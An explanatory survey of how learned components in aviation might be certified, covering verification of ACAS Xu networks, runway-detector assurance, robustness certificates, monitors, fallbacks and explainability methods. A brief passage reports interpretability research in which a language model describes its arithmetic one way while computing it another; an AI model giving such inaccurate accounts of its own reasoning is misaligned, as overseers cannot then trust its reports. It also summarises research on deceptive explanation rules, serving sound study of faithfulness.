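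These results show that the network can give wrong outputs, but not how often it would do so in flight. Some of its inputs also depend on one another non-linearly, so the researchers had to fix one angle in each analysis to keep the constraints linear. A proof obtained this way would apply only to the chosen angle, but the counterexamples still count because one genuine case is enough to show a problem. Developers can also add them to the training data, since the right manoeuvre is usually clear once someone has found the situation.

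### How large a network can be

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the annual competition in which their developers compare them. Seven tools completed the 2025 edition, which had 25 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates a range that each layer's values cannot leave. If the output range satisfies the rule, the tool has proved the rule. Otherwise, it splits the problem and tries again with tighter ranges. It runs on graphics processors and can handle convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, as well as recurrent networks and transformers.

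The problems still include the ACAS Xu networks, but they also include VGG-16, an image classifier with roughly 138 million weights. Tools can't prove every property of a network this large. Each question has a time limit, and the limits for one set of problems can total at most six hours. Robustness proofs address a typical question about an image classifier, which is whether small changes to one particular image can alter its classification. Another of the tools, NNV, has a method for larger networks and inputs, but it gives only probabilistic guarantees.

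The number of inputs affects how hard a network is to verify as much as the number of weights does. A verifier can divide the range of each of ACAS Xu's five inputs in half and examine the resulting 32 boxes separately. Doing the same for an image of only 128 pixels would produce 2¹²⁸ boxes. Cofer therefore thought in 2023 that learned components might reach the highest assurance levels if they had a few numerical inputs with known limits, but not if they processed images.

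The competition's scoring also reflects how hard it is to trust a proof. A correct answer earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150. If two tools disagree, the judges accept a claimed violation only if the tool supplies a counterexample that they can confirm by running the network on it. This check catches a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. An authority that relied on such proofs for certification would need further evidence that the verifier is sound.

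### When examples are all there is

Nobody can write Q for the runway detector, so faster verifiers would not solve its problem. Developers use the operational design domain and the dataset instead. The operational design domain might cover, for example, daytime approaches to paved runways with at least five kilometres of visibility. In the planned aviation standard, as Cofer outlines it, developers derive this domain from the requirements on the surrounding system and then have to show that their data are complete and representative for it.

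The domain and the data together resemble a specification. The domain corresponds to P because it defines the inputs on which the detector must work. The labels correspond to Q, but only for the images in the dataset. The developers assume that the right answers for all other images in the domain follow the same pattern.

Much is lost in this substitution. In conventional software, tracing and coverage can reveal a missing requirement, but nothing comparable in the network reveals that a kind of image is missing from the data. A wrong label is also harder to recognise as an error, because the label is part of the specification and a network that reproduces the mistake satisfies that specification. Finally, the domain is described in words such as "fog" and "dusk", whereas the network receives pixels. Cofer suggests measuring a dataset's completeness by the scenarios it contains instead of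 its pixels, but in his presentation this is an open question.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of conditions matters. This report by General Electric companies for the FAA studies a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line of a runway. The training images come from a flight simulator and show a single runway in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under an overcast sky. A version trained only on afternoon images had an error score of 3.3 in the afternoon and 68.9 at night. With all four conditions in the training data, the scores were between 2.7 and 3.7 by day and 15.7 at night. The night score is much better, but whether night belongs in the operational design domain depends on how large an error is safe, which can't be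 judged from a score that merges position and heading into one number.

### Arguing for correctness from data

GE's work for the FAA applies the Overarching Properties to learned components, with one argument for each property. For a real product, the applicant would need evidence for every premise of these arguments.

*Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) begins with an easy case, a battery that keeps the flight data recorder running for several minutes after the aircraft loses normal power. One neural network estimates the battery's state of health, meaning its capacity compared with that of a new battery, and another estimates its remaining charge. The worst failure is minor, so the system has assurance level D.

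Here the engineers could write a precise requirement: the monitor must signal that maintenance is needed when the state of health is below 70%, with a tolerance of 1% either way. They could also find the right answer for any battery by discharging it and measuring its capacity, so a reference exists, although each value requires an experiment.

While developing the networks, the engineers realised that requirements on behaviour were not enough, so they added requirements on the data. A network has to extrapolate if its training data don't cover the whole operating range, and it may be inaccurate wherever the data have gaps. The data came from four lithium-ion batteries on a NASA test bench. For the state of health, the team trained the network on three batteries and compared its estimates with measurements from the fourth. This is reasonable for a research project, but one unseen battery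 cannot establish a tolerance of 1% for every battery that an airline might install. The team also assumed that discharging in the laboratory resembles discharging in service.

The 2026 report covers a much harder case. In its hypothetical system, three cameras on the nose and wings each feed a neural network that estimates the aircraft's position on the runway after touchdown. A flight management system combines the estimates and steers the aircraft along the centre line through the autopilot. A failure could be catastrophic, so Paul and colleagues assume assurance level A.

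The argument for intent requires correct, complete and verifiable requirements, as well as development data that suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples. The argument for correctness covers the training process, the verification of the finished model and a second verification on the aircraft's computer. Both verifications must use data that the developers have never had access to, since they might otherwise tune the model to pass. Conventional parts of the system must meet the usual standards. These parts include the software that crops each image, removes the colour and reduces it to 8 by 16 pixels. The model's original creators processed the images this way to keep the network small enough for Marabou to verify.

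The report gives the structure of an argument but hardly any of the evidence. It gives no method for showing that a premise is true, and it lists the testing of representative data as an unsolved problem. The dataset contains images only from the camera on the right wing, although the system also has cameras on the nose and the left wing. The main requirement is that the network must compute the angle between the aircraft and the centre line, but no permitted error is given. Without one, no test result can count as a failure, so the premise that the requirements are complete and verifiable isn't met. The engineers set such a limit for the battery, and they would need one far more for an aircraft on a runway.

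### Behaviour that nobody asked for

Innocuity means that anything beyond the intended behaviour is harmless. This is even harder to argue, because engineers cannot identify what is extra in a neural network as they can in conventional code.

At level D, Cofer proposes black-box testing against the software's requirements. This reveals nothing about unintended functions, but may be enough when the worst outcome is minor. To assess unintended behaviour at higher levels, he asks how the network responds to inputs between its training examples, to small disturbances, and to inputs near the limits of the operational design domain. Unlike the FAA's definition of unintended behaviour, his also covers unexpected harmful behaviour well inside the domain.

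Formal verification can partly show that a small network behaves correctly. A proof that ACAS Xu never advises a strong turn at large vertical separation would rule out that behaviour without anyone having to find which combination of weights might cause it. But such a proof rules out only behaviour that someone has thought of and can describe as a constraint. Cofer also accepts mathematical reasoning or extremely dense training and test data as a justification, but only for simple networks.

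For the runway system, Paul and colleagues start from the effects of the component's behaviour. They define a failure condition as any behaviour that could contribute to a violation of the system's safety assessment. This includes wrong answers to unfamiliar images, even though engineers expect a network to give some. The safety assessment must identify all these conditions, and each one must have a requirement that makes it harmless, either on the component or on the equipment that uses its output. If both premises are true, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm, so the argument doesn't depend on knowing what each part does.

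This is a sensible way to deal with the lack of traceable code, but it relies mostly on the rest of the system to guard against wrong answers. An input filter is supposed to stop images that differ too much from the training data. The report also leaves open how to define "too much" for images. To catch wrong answers on normal images, the engineers rely on three cameras and three networks. The flight management system must announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

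The example shows how hard it is to make a failure harmless. Networks trained on similar images may make the same mistake at the same time, for instance at night, in which case their estimates agree and the system gives no warning. If the system does give a warning, the aircraft no longer has a usable position estimate, and the report's hazard assessment classifies that loss as catastrophic too. A pilot might be able to take over, but the system is also meant to work without one. Paul and colleagues present the three-camera arrangement only as a simple illustration, so better protection may be possible. They also concede that, in real environments, it is hard to prove that engineers have identified every failure condition, and the argument for innocuity depends on their having done so.

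## How is robustness shown, and what protects the system when it fails?

Engineers expect a runway detector to be wrong on some images, so an applicant has to show how well it handles disturbed inputs and what happens in the aircraft when it fails. Delseny and colleagues draw robustness and resilience as two rings around the component's normal working conditions. In the inner ring, robustness, the component still gives acceptable answers. In the outer ring, resilience, it fails but other equipment contains the failure, and beyond that ring the whole system fails.

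DO-178C already requires conventional software to be robust, meaning that it must keep operating correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions. Developers write requirements for cases such as an invalid value, a failed sensor or a timer that overflows, then review and test the code against those requirements. They can list these cases for a program that reads an altitude and the position of the landing gear, but nobody can list them all for a program that processes camera images.

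### Local and global robustness

A robustness certificate proves local robustness, meaning that every image within a distance δ of a given image x₀ gets the same answer as x₀. Global robustness also covers abnormal inputs, such as images from a damaged camera, and unknown inputs, which come from conditions that nobody specified.

Proofs of local robustness don't establish global robustness, because each one covers only the neighbourhood of an image the engineers already have, and an unknown input will usually lie outside all the neighbourhoods they have checked. Local robustness also doesn't make a classifier useful, since one that answers "no runway" to everything is locally robust at every image and for every distance. Sometimes the right answer changes as the image degrades. If mud gradually covers the lens, the detector should at some point stop reporting a runway, even though a network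 that kept reporting it would be more locally robust.

Every certificate also depends on a measure of distance. Most research uses either the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared changes in all pixel values) or the largest change in any single value. Delseny and colleagues stress that the analyst chooses the measure, and that a good one is very hard to design for inputs as large as images.

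*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends research on these distances against two opposite objections. The first is that real attackers don't confine themselves to tiny changes. For example, researchers have made vehicles mistake stop signs for speed limit signs by sticking patches on the signs. The second is that the proofs allow for attackers who can alter every pixel of a camera's output as they like, which few can do. The paper replies that stability under tiny changes is a minimum requirement, and this is a sensible view for certification. Failing the requirement is cause for concern, but meeting it shows little about how a network handles real disturbances.

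### Attacks and proofs

The check that takes the least computation is to attack the network. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels in small steps, each in the direction that increases the loss, while staying within distance δ of the original image. If the answer changes, the network is not locally robust at that image, but if it stays the same, a stronger attack might still change it. The share of test images that withstand the attack is therefore only an upper limit on the share at which the network is locally robust, and a stronger attack may lower that limit.

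A proof covers all attacks within δ, including future ones. Mangal and colleagues measure the result as verified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which a proof succeeds. If a classifier is right on 950 of 1,000 test images and the proof succeeds for 800 of those, its verified robust accuracy is 80%. According to a theorem in their paper, the expected accuracy under any disturbance within δ is at least the verified robust accuracy over all images of the kind tested. The 80% comes from a sample, so the value over all such images may differ, but Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, puts that value above 74% with 99.9% confidence.

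The theorem assumes that images with different correct answers are at least 2δ apart. Mangal and colleagues call this assumption mild, which is fair for photographs of clearly different objects but doubtful for a runway in thickening fog. As the contrast fades, an image with a runway and one without become almost identical, and no classifier can be both correct and robust on the two images.

### Verification, Lipschitz networks and smoothing

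Engineers can obtain a proof by running a verifier on the finished model. Complete verifiers, such as Reluplex, settle every question given enough time. Incomplete verifiers only calculate limits on the network's scores, so they are faster but may reach no conclusion even when the network is robust. Mangal and colleagues cite 2021 competition results in which leading methods could take five minutes per image and settled at most 80% of the cases on a small image network. Such tools can produce evidence before approval, but they are far too slow to check each image in flight.

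Another approach is to build a network whose output cannot change quickly. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for all x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖.

Suppose the scores for "runway" and "no runway" each have L = 1, and "runway" leads by 0.8. A disturbance of size d lowers the leading score by at most d and raises the other by at most d, so the answer cannot change while 2d is less than 0.8. The guaranteed distance is therefore 0.4. In general, it is the lead divided by 2L, which takes almost no time to compute once L is known.

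Keeping L small is hard because the constants of successive layers multiply. Ten layers that can each double a difference give an L of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a lead of 0.8 then guarantees an unchanged answer only within a distance of 0.0004. Developers of Lipschitz networks therefore restrict the layers during training. The resulting limit on the rate of change keeps the answer stable for all inputs, even unknown ones, but does not guarantee that the answer is sensible.

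Randomised smoothing works with almost any network. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each copy, runs the network on all of them and reports the most frequent answer. The guarantee applies to this vote and not to the network's answer to the original image. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the winning answer with probability at least p, then no disturbance with a Euclidean length below

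R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the vote. Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula comes from the worst case. Of all networks that answer "runway" on a share p of the noisy copies, the one most easily upset by a disturbance in a given direction separates its answers with a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. If the image moves a distance d towards this boundary, the share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). The share stays above one half, so "runway" still wins the vote, as long as d is less than R.

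Nobody knows p exactly, so engineers estimate it from samples. To claim that p is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence, they need at least 688 noisy copies, and the network must give the same answer for all of them. Up to one such claim in a thousand may be false. Mangal and colleagues give 99.9% as the usual minimum confidence for a public ranking of these methods. They add that sampling takes so much computation that researchers typically evaluate smoothing on only 1% of the validation images in ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs.

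### What a guaranteed distance covers

If the noise has σ = 0.5, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the guaranteed distance is about 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so a disturbance that changes each value by ε has length ε · √150,528, or about 388ε. The guarantee therefore covers a change of about 1.16/388 = 0.003 per value, which is about three quarters of one grey level on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

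Stronger noise would increase the guaranteed distance, but at σ = 0.5 the noise already amounts to half the range from black to white, and the network has to recognise the runway through it. More samples would increase the distance only a little, to about 1.9 if the network gave the same answer for 100,000 noisy copies.

Weather and dirt cause much larger changes. A light haze that brightens every value by a tenth of the scale moves the image by about 39, more than thirty times the guaranteed distance. A smudge of 10 by 10 pixels that changes each value by half the scale moves it by 8.7. A person would probably still see the runway in both images.

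A proof about fog therefore needs a description of fog instead of a distance between pixels. A simple one is

x(a) = (1 − a) · x₀ + a · g,

where g is a uniformly grey image and a is the density of the fog. The images with densities from 0 to 0.3 all lie on one line, so a verifier has to search a single dimension instead of 150,528. Mangal and colleagues report that researchers have treated rotated images in a similar way, by limiting the angle of rotation.

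Such a proof covers only the disturbances its formula describes, and real ones can be more complicated. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, glare depends on the sun and the lens, and dirt can have any shape. Delseny and colleagues ask whether each model of disturbances represents the conditions in operation. Mangal and colleagues doubt that anyone can give a general formal definition of when two images show the same thing. A second network could measure the similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

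### Training for robustness

Mangal and colleagues argue that robustness certificates are mainly useful when the network is trained for them. On an ordinary network, complete verifiers are too slow and fast ones are often too imprecise. If developers build a fast verifier into the loss function, training favours weights that the verifier can handle well. Where a comparison is possible, networks trained this way have reached substantially higher verified robust accuracy than networks hardened against known attacks and verified only afterwards. The proofs can also be fast enough to accompany every output in operation.

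The paper also disputes that robustness must reduce accuracy. If images with different correct answers are far enough apart, some function with a limited rate of change is both accurate and robust. But training may not find that function, and the fading runway doesn't meet the condition. Mangal and colleagues are more convincing when they reject the hope that larger models and datasets will solve the problem on their own. Adversarial images, which an attacker constructs to cause a mistake, are almost by design unlike anything in a natural collection, and in 2023 researchers were still finding them for the largest models.

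This argument matters more to developers than to authorities. Developers who want a large guaranteed distance must plan for it before training, because it is hard to add later. An assessor, however, can calculate a Lipschitz limit from the frozen weights, rerun the verifier or repeat the smoothing test without knowing anything about the training. A rule that prescribes a training technique, like the one Anisetti and colleagues' malware detector failed, is then an indirect way to get a result that the assessor can check directly. The training still matters in one respect: if the developers trained the model on the test images, its verified robust accuracy will probably be too high, and an assessor can't normally detect this from the weights alone.

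### Monitors and fallbacks

A machine-learning component is robust only within limits, so the system needs protection against inputs outside them. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 US project, still calls for better methods of managing uncertainty in learned models. The project also examined run-time assurance, in which a component is monitored during operation and the system intervenes if it behaves incorrectly.

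A monitor checks the component's inputs, outputs or internal values. In a common arrangement called the simplex architecture, a decision block switches from the learned controller to a backup when the monitor detects an error. The backup performs less well, but engineers have much stronger evidence that it is safe.

A simple monitor can check whether a sensor value is within its permitted range or arrives at the expected rate. A monitor can also compare the current situation with the operational design domain, for instance by measuring visibility with a separate instrument. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) presents a framework from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) for developing, simulating and monitoring this domain.

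It is much harder to tell from the image itself whether it differs too much from the training data. Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to do this, and Delseny and colleagues describe several kinds. One compares the statistics of inputs and outputs in operation with those from the learning phase. Another records which nodes are active on the training images and raises an alarm when a new image produces an unfamiliar pattern. A third uses a generative model to estimate how probable an image is given the training data, but some generative models have assigned a high probability to images from an entirely different dataset. In 2021, the white paper concluded that these detectors were not guaranteed to be reliable.

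Robustness proofs can also serve as a monitor. Mangal and colleagues describe a classifier that answers only if a proof of local robustness succeeds for the current image. The proof shows that no disturbance of size δ or less has changed the answer. If it fails, the classifier abstains, and the system can reject the image or ask a person. The check can miss larger disturbances, because a network may give a stable but wrong answer to an image full of fog.

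Redundancy is another standard protection. With two components, the system can detect a disagreement and switch to a safe state, and with three it can outvote a faulty one and keep operating. This helps only if the components don't fail together, which engineers try to prevent by making them different. According to Delseny and colleagues, different training datasets protect against corrupted data, different types of model protect against the weaknesses of one type, and different sensors protect against weaknesses around particular inputs. They consider it an open challenge to measure how much protection such differences provide.

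### When the monitor and the detector fail together

The rate of undetected errors is

P(undetected error) = P(error) × P(monitor misses it, given an error).

Suppose the runway detector is wrong on one image in 10,000 and its monitor misses one error in 1,000. If every error is equally likely to escape the monitor, one image in 10 million produces an undetected error. Now suppose that a tenth of the errors happen in fog and the monitor misses all of those. The rate of undetected errors rises to about 1/10,000 × 1/10, or one in 100,000. This is about a hundred times worse, even though the monitor works as well as before on the other nine tenths of the errors.

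The monitor's miss rate therefore has to be measured on the detector's own errors, in the proportions that occur in service. A monitor that recognises 99.9% of cat photographs as unfamiliar may still miss the detector's errors in fog. If the detector is wrong once in 10,000 images, collecting 1,000 errors for this measurement takes about 10 million labelled images. Tambon and colleagues found that papers from 2015 to 2020 mostly studied robustness, out-of-distribution detection and other aspects of certification separately.

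False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. If this monitor also raised an alarm on 1% of correct answers, a million images would produce about 100 errors and 10,000 false alarms, so roughly 99% of alarms would be false. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the fallback is as safe as the detector, but not in a system like GE's runway alignment, where losing the position estimate is itself catastrophic.

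### How EASA treats protective architecture

The structure of EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning suggests that a monitor or fallback supplements the assurance of a network's data and training and does not replace it. The paper lists "AI safety risk mitigation" as one of four building blocks, alongside trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance and human factors. It has about two pages on risk mitigation and nearly forty on learning assurance.

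The concept paper is not definitive guidance, but EASA may refer to it in individual certification projects. So for now, applicants probably have to negotiate the credit case by case. A further edition, which EASA (2026) still described as "proposed" in a paper for a September conference, adds reinforcement learning and other techniques. The agency has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act.

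Existing aviation rules also allow credit for the protections around a part when its assurance level is set. If a conventional fallback reliably catches the network's errors, the network might receive a lower level than the function it serves, while the fallback and the switch keep the function's level. This could determine whether the network can be certified, as long as EASA does not accept learned components at the two highest levels.

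### A collision-avoidance network with a safety net

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* presents such a design for ACAS Xu, in which neural networks replace most of the bulky lookup tables. Pagetti (2023), who worked on the design, explains that it has a conventional fallback, called a safety net, for situations in which the networks don't reproduce the tables well. The safety net consists of the parts of the tables that the networks get wrong.

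The networks were first trained on every entry in the tables and evaluated on the same entries, because the aim was to memorise the tables. Normally this would be a mistake, since it can't reveal whether a network has only memorised its examples. The networks were least accurate at very short range, where the possible advisories have almost equal ratings in the tables.

The designers then divided the possible encounters into boxes with table entries at the corners. A network passes in a box if every advisory it can give there matches the table's advisory for at least one corner. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives the same advisory at every corner, so the network must give that one. DeepPoly, a fast but incomplete verifier, settled many of the boxes in about 15 minutes. Complete verifiers, including Reluplex, took two to three days to settle the rest.

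Any box that fails goes into the safety net. In flight, a conventional program finds which box the current encounter falls in. If that box is on the list of failures, the system takes the advisory from the stored part of the table. Otherwise, it uses the network.

The safety net is very small for the two network shapes the designers selected. For each, the list of failed boxes takes up about 4 kB, which at 24 bytes per box is roughly 170 of 304,000 boxes. With the networks from the earlier ACAS Xu research, the list takes up 974 kB, or about 40,000 boxes.

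This switch avoids the problem of correlated failures because it doesn't have to detect errors as they happen. The designers know in advance where the network deviates from the table, so the switch should miss no deviations within the encounters they analysed, as long as the verifiers are right.

Those encounters are only part of what the system has to handle. The designers assumed that the two aircraft had already lost vertical separation and flew at constant speeds, 438 feet per second for the system's own aircraft and 414 for the intruder. They argue that this is the worst case most of the time, since decisions at lower speeds are similar. An authority would presumably ask about the remaining cases. Covering all speeds would take about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many, and at the same rate the complete verifiers would need eight to ten months. That is long but feasible for an aircraft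 programme, especially with several computers.

The designers also set out a structured argument with 120 elements for the whole system. In their view, the ten rules that Katz and colleagues checked are not enough for certification. The authorities have recognised the tables as a standard, but the designers don't rely on agreement with the tables alone. They also run simulated encounters to compare the new system with the original one.

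In this design, the tables are both the reference used to find the network's errors and the fallback when it fails. A runway detector has no such reference or fallback, because nobody can list in advance the images on which it will fail, and a conventional program that found the runway equally well would make the network unnecessary. The system must instead fall back on a different action, such as abandoning the landing and climbing away, and rely on a fallible monitor to decide when to do so.

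## Must a learned component be explainable to be certified?

When the runway detector makes a mistake, people will want to know why, for different reasons. An engineer needs to know what in the image misled the network so she can correct the data or the training. An assessor has to judge whether good results on the test images will continue on other images. The pilot has seconds to decide whether to believe the marker on the display, and a doctor who gets a cancer warning from a learned component has a similar decision to make, with more time. After an accident, an investigator has to reconstruct what the component received and how it responded.

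Delseny and colleagues expect ordinary users to need information that is easy to interpret, with little detail about the processing, and developers to need precise and complete information. By their definition, someone understands a system if they can work out how it will behave without running an experiment. An explanation only has to be precise enough to allow such predictions, just as nobody needs general relativity to predict the path of a ball. But it must be clear under which conditions the explanation holds.

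### What EASA asks for

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. As Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, EASA separates development explainability, which helps engineers and auditors trace and justify the model's behaviour, from operational explainability, which helps pilots, controllers and other end users interpret its outputs. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) lists a third kind, for governance and maintenance once the system is in service. EASA's 2024 concept paper, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, places this third kind and development explainability under AI assurance, and operational explainability under human factors.

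EASA wants the system to record data for investigators, and for monitoring its use and reassessing its safety. If the recording includes the images and the exact version of the model, an investigator can replay the failure, because a frozen model gives the same output for the same images. The replay shows what happened, but the investigator still needs one of the methods below to find out why.

EASA has already found the top-level safety rules inadequate on explainability, although Vidot and colleagues expected those rules to stay the same for machine learning. The gap was in the certification specifications for smaller aeroplanes, for which applicants had proposed neural networks. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) therefore set a special condition, a requirement that an authority adds when a design has novel features. The condition requires applicants to meet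 every applicable objective of the first concept paper, including those on explainability.

The agency's two latest texts, NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) and Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper (June 2026), are still proposals, but both keep the requirement. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the key elements of the NPA's framework, which adjusts its requirements to the AI system's authority and effect on safety. EASA says the general aim is to give users, organisations and authorities the information they need to understand the system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. The level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. For operation, the agency suggests asking applicants how they handle alerts, explanations, override and training, and whether the human can realistically do what they expect when something goes wrong.

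EASA announced that its proposed Issue 3 extends the guidance to advanced automation. Such a system may operate with little or no human intervention in real time, so there may be nobody to read an operational explanation. Engineers, assessors and investigators would still need their own explanations.

None of this sets a threshold for passing. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that applicants may choose a more interpretable type of model or apply techniques such as heat maps and rule extraction, and that EASA expects additional safety measures where full insight isn't achievable. The hardest part of the definition to meet is "reliable". An explanation that looks sensible but doesn't match what the model does is not reliable, so an applicant has to show that the explanation is faithful to the model.

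### Decision trees

A decision tree's explanation is always faithful, because the checks that explain an answer are the same ones the tree uses to produce it. For example, an engineer could ask a pilot whether it makes sense to turn right when the intruder is closer than 3,000 feet, approaching and on the left.

Large trees are harder to read, since twenty successive checks allow up to about a million (2²⁰) paths. Expert systems, which were popular in the 1990s and reasoned with explicit if-then rules, had a similar problem. According to Delseny and colleagues, users couldn't follow the decisions because of the number of rules and the opaque way the programs selected them, and listing the rules that had fired didn't help enough. Trees are also poorly suited to camera images, because the brightness of any one pixel reveals almost nothing about whether there is a runway. Combining many trees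 improves accuracy on other kinds of data, but the white paper rates such combinations as inefficient on images. The combined trees also no longer form a short list of rules.

### Heat maps

For image networks, the usual explanation is a heat map, also called a saliency map, which colours the pixels that influenced the answer most. The simplest version measures how much the network's score s for "runway" would change if pixel i became slightly brighter:

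importance of pixel i = |∂s/∂xᵢ|.

A computer can calculate this for all pixels at once by working backwards through the network, much as it does in training. Other methods hide parts of the image and measure how the score changes.

Heat maps can help people find faults. Delseny and colleagues mention a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, deliberately trained it this way, with snow in all the wolf pictures and none of the husky pictures. They showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 students who knew machine learning. At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier. After seeing which parts of each image had determined the answer, only 3 did, and the number who suspected the snow rose from 12 to 25. This fault was easy to see, though, because snow is a visible region of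 the image. An engineer looking at a map that highlights the runway threshold can't tell whether the network responds to the painted stripes, their contrast or the shape of the asphalt.

*Explainable AI* (2026), a paper on machine learning in science, proposes heat maps and methods for discovering causes as a route to certification. These could show whether a system relies on physically meaningful features or on accidental correlations, much as a structural inspection reveals more than a record of past loads. The comparison holds only if a heat map accurately shows which features the system uses, and some heat maps do not.

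Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on the learned weights should change. Maps based on plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM. But maps from guided backpropagation, another popular method, hardly changed when the upper layers were randomised. They still outlined the object, much as a simple edge detector would, although the network could no longer recognise it. An assessor could not learn anything about the runway detector from such a map, even if it outlined the runway neatly.

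A map that passes the test depends on the weights, but it may still not be faithful. Engineers can also cover the pixels that a map marks as important and check whether the score drops more than when they cover others. However, the covered image may be unlike anything in the training data, so the score could drop because of the covering itself rather than the loss of those pixels.

### Rules extracted from a network

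Engineers use rule extraction to try to make a network as readable as a decision tree. In one common approach, they run the network on many inputs, record its answers and train a tree to imitate them. The tree's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network. A tree with 99% fidelity to a collision-avoidance network could still disagree with it in most encounters at very short range.

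Rules that explain a classifier may give the same answers as the classifier for different reasons. In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) demonstrated this with a classifier for bail decisions that relied on race and gender. They constructed rules that closely imitated its answers but used other, correlated features, so the rules did not reveal the reliance on race and gender. In their user study, such explanations misled domain experts into trusting the classifier. An aviation example would be a set of rules that attributes a detector's answers to visibility when the network actually relies on the time of day. The rules would match the network's answers as long as visibility was good by day and poor by night, but would fail on a clear night.

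A verifier such as Reluplex may be able to determine whether a rule extracted from a small network matches the network's behavior, but even a proven rule doesn't show how the network reaches its answers. Rule extraction is therefore most useful for networks with few inputs, because verifiers work best on them, but these are also the networks engineers can most easily manage without it.

### Internal representations

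Other researchers try to interpret the values inside the network. Between input and output, a network forms its own features. Delseny and colleagues expected that developers might need to know about these features but left open whether end users would. Many researchers now interpret the internal values with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks them down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers then label a feature based on the inputs that activate it.

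In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to one of Anthropic's language models. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence of faithfulness than a plausible label, because the explanation correctly predicted the effect of an intervention. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

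The same paper shows why nobody should rely on a model's own account of its reasoning. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Its features indicated that it had instead estimated the rough sum along one path and computed the last digit along another.

Labels without interventions are much weaker evidence. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The features scored about as well on an automatic measure of interpretability as those from trained models. Adebayo and colleagues had found essentially the same thing for some heat maps seven years earlier, with a less sophisticated method. Research on language models may not carry over to a camera network, but an applicant who presents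 labelled features of a runway detector should at least compare them with features from a network with random weights, and change the features to see whether the output changes as the labels predict.

### Explanations for the person who must act

Operational explanations can fail even when they are faithful. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had air traffic controllers comment aloud as they watched two programs control a simulated sector. Hawk follows rules, and Falcon optimises the plans of several aircraft together. Neither was learned from data. For a selected aircraft, the display highlighted the other aircraft that limited what it could safely do, and Falcon also showed its complete plans.

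The highlighting helped the controllers find a fault. Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk because it was catching up with another, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which the controllers considered "basically nothing". They concluded that Hawk was too cautious. They had mixed feelings about Falcon's plans, which gave them more information but also "a lot to interpret". Even Hawk baffled them once, when it kept directing an aircraft that a competent controller would have released to its own navigation.

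Transparency lets controllers judge whether an agent deserves trust, but Procter and colleagues conclude that it doesn't guarantee trust. Controllers lost confidence in the agent when they saw it repeat a mistake. This is a good outcome for a safety authority, since explanations should help people reject bad advice as well as accept good advice. But the study is preliminary, and gives neither the number of controllers nor a comparison without the displays. The controllers were also watching a simulation, so they had time to discuss what they saw. A pilot close to the ground in fog doesn't have that time and would probably find a heat map distracting. A clear warning that the estimate is unreliable would be more useful.

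### Whether an authority should insist

The main argument for requiring explainability is that it helps engineers predict how a component will behave in cases nobody has tested. An engineer who knows that a detector relies on painted runway markings can predict that it will have trouble when snow covers the runway, even if the test set contains no snow. Without that knowledge, she can only assume that the detector will do as well on new images as on similar ones in the test set. Delseny and colleagues add that a precise and correct explanation would let the certification authority properly understand the design it is assessing.

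*Explainable AI* concedes that a perfect model would need no explanation, since it would never fail. This concession barely weakens the argument, because an authority can't know in advance that a model is perfect, and an explanation might be one way to find out that it isn't.

A more serious objection is that aviation already accepts components it can't fully explain. Authorities certify aircraft that depend on modern processors, even though these are extremely complex and their manufacturers don't disclose every detail of the design. Delseny and colleagues reply that the comparison fails because processors have long service experience and a well-defined input domain. A widely used processor will have run for an enormous number of hours before it flies, and it executes instructions from a documented list. A new runway detector has no such record, and nobody can list the images it may receive.

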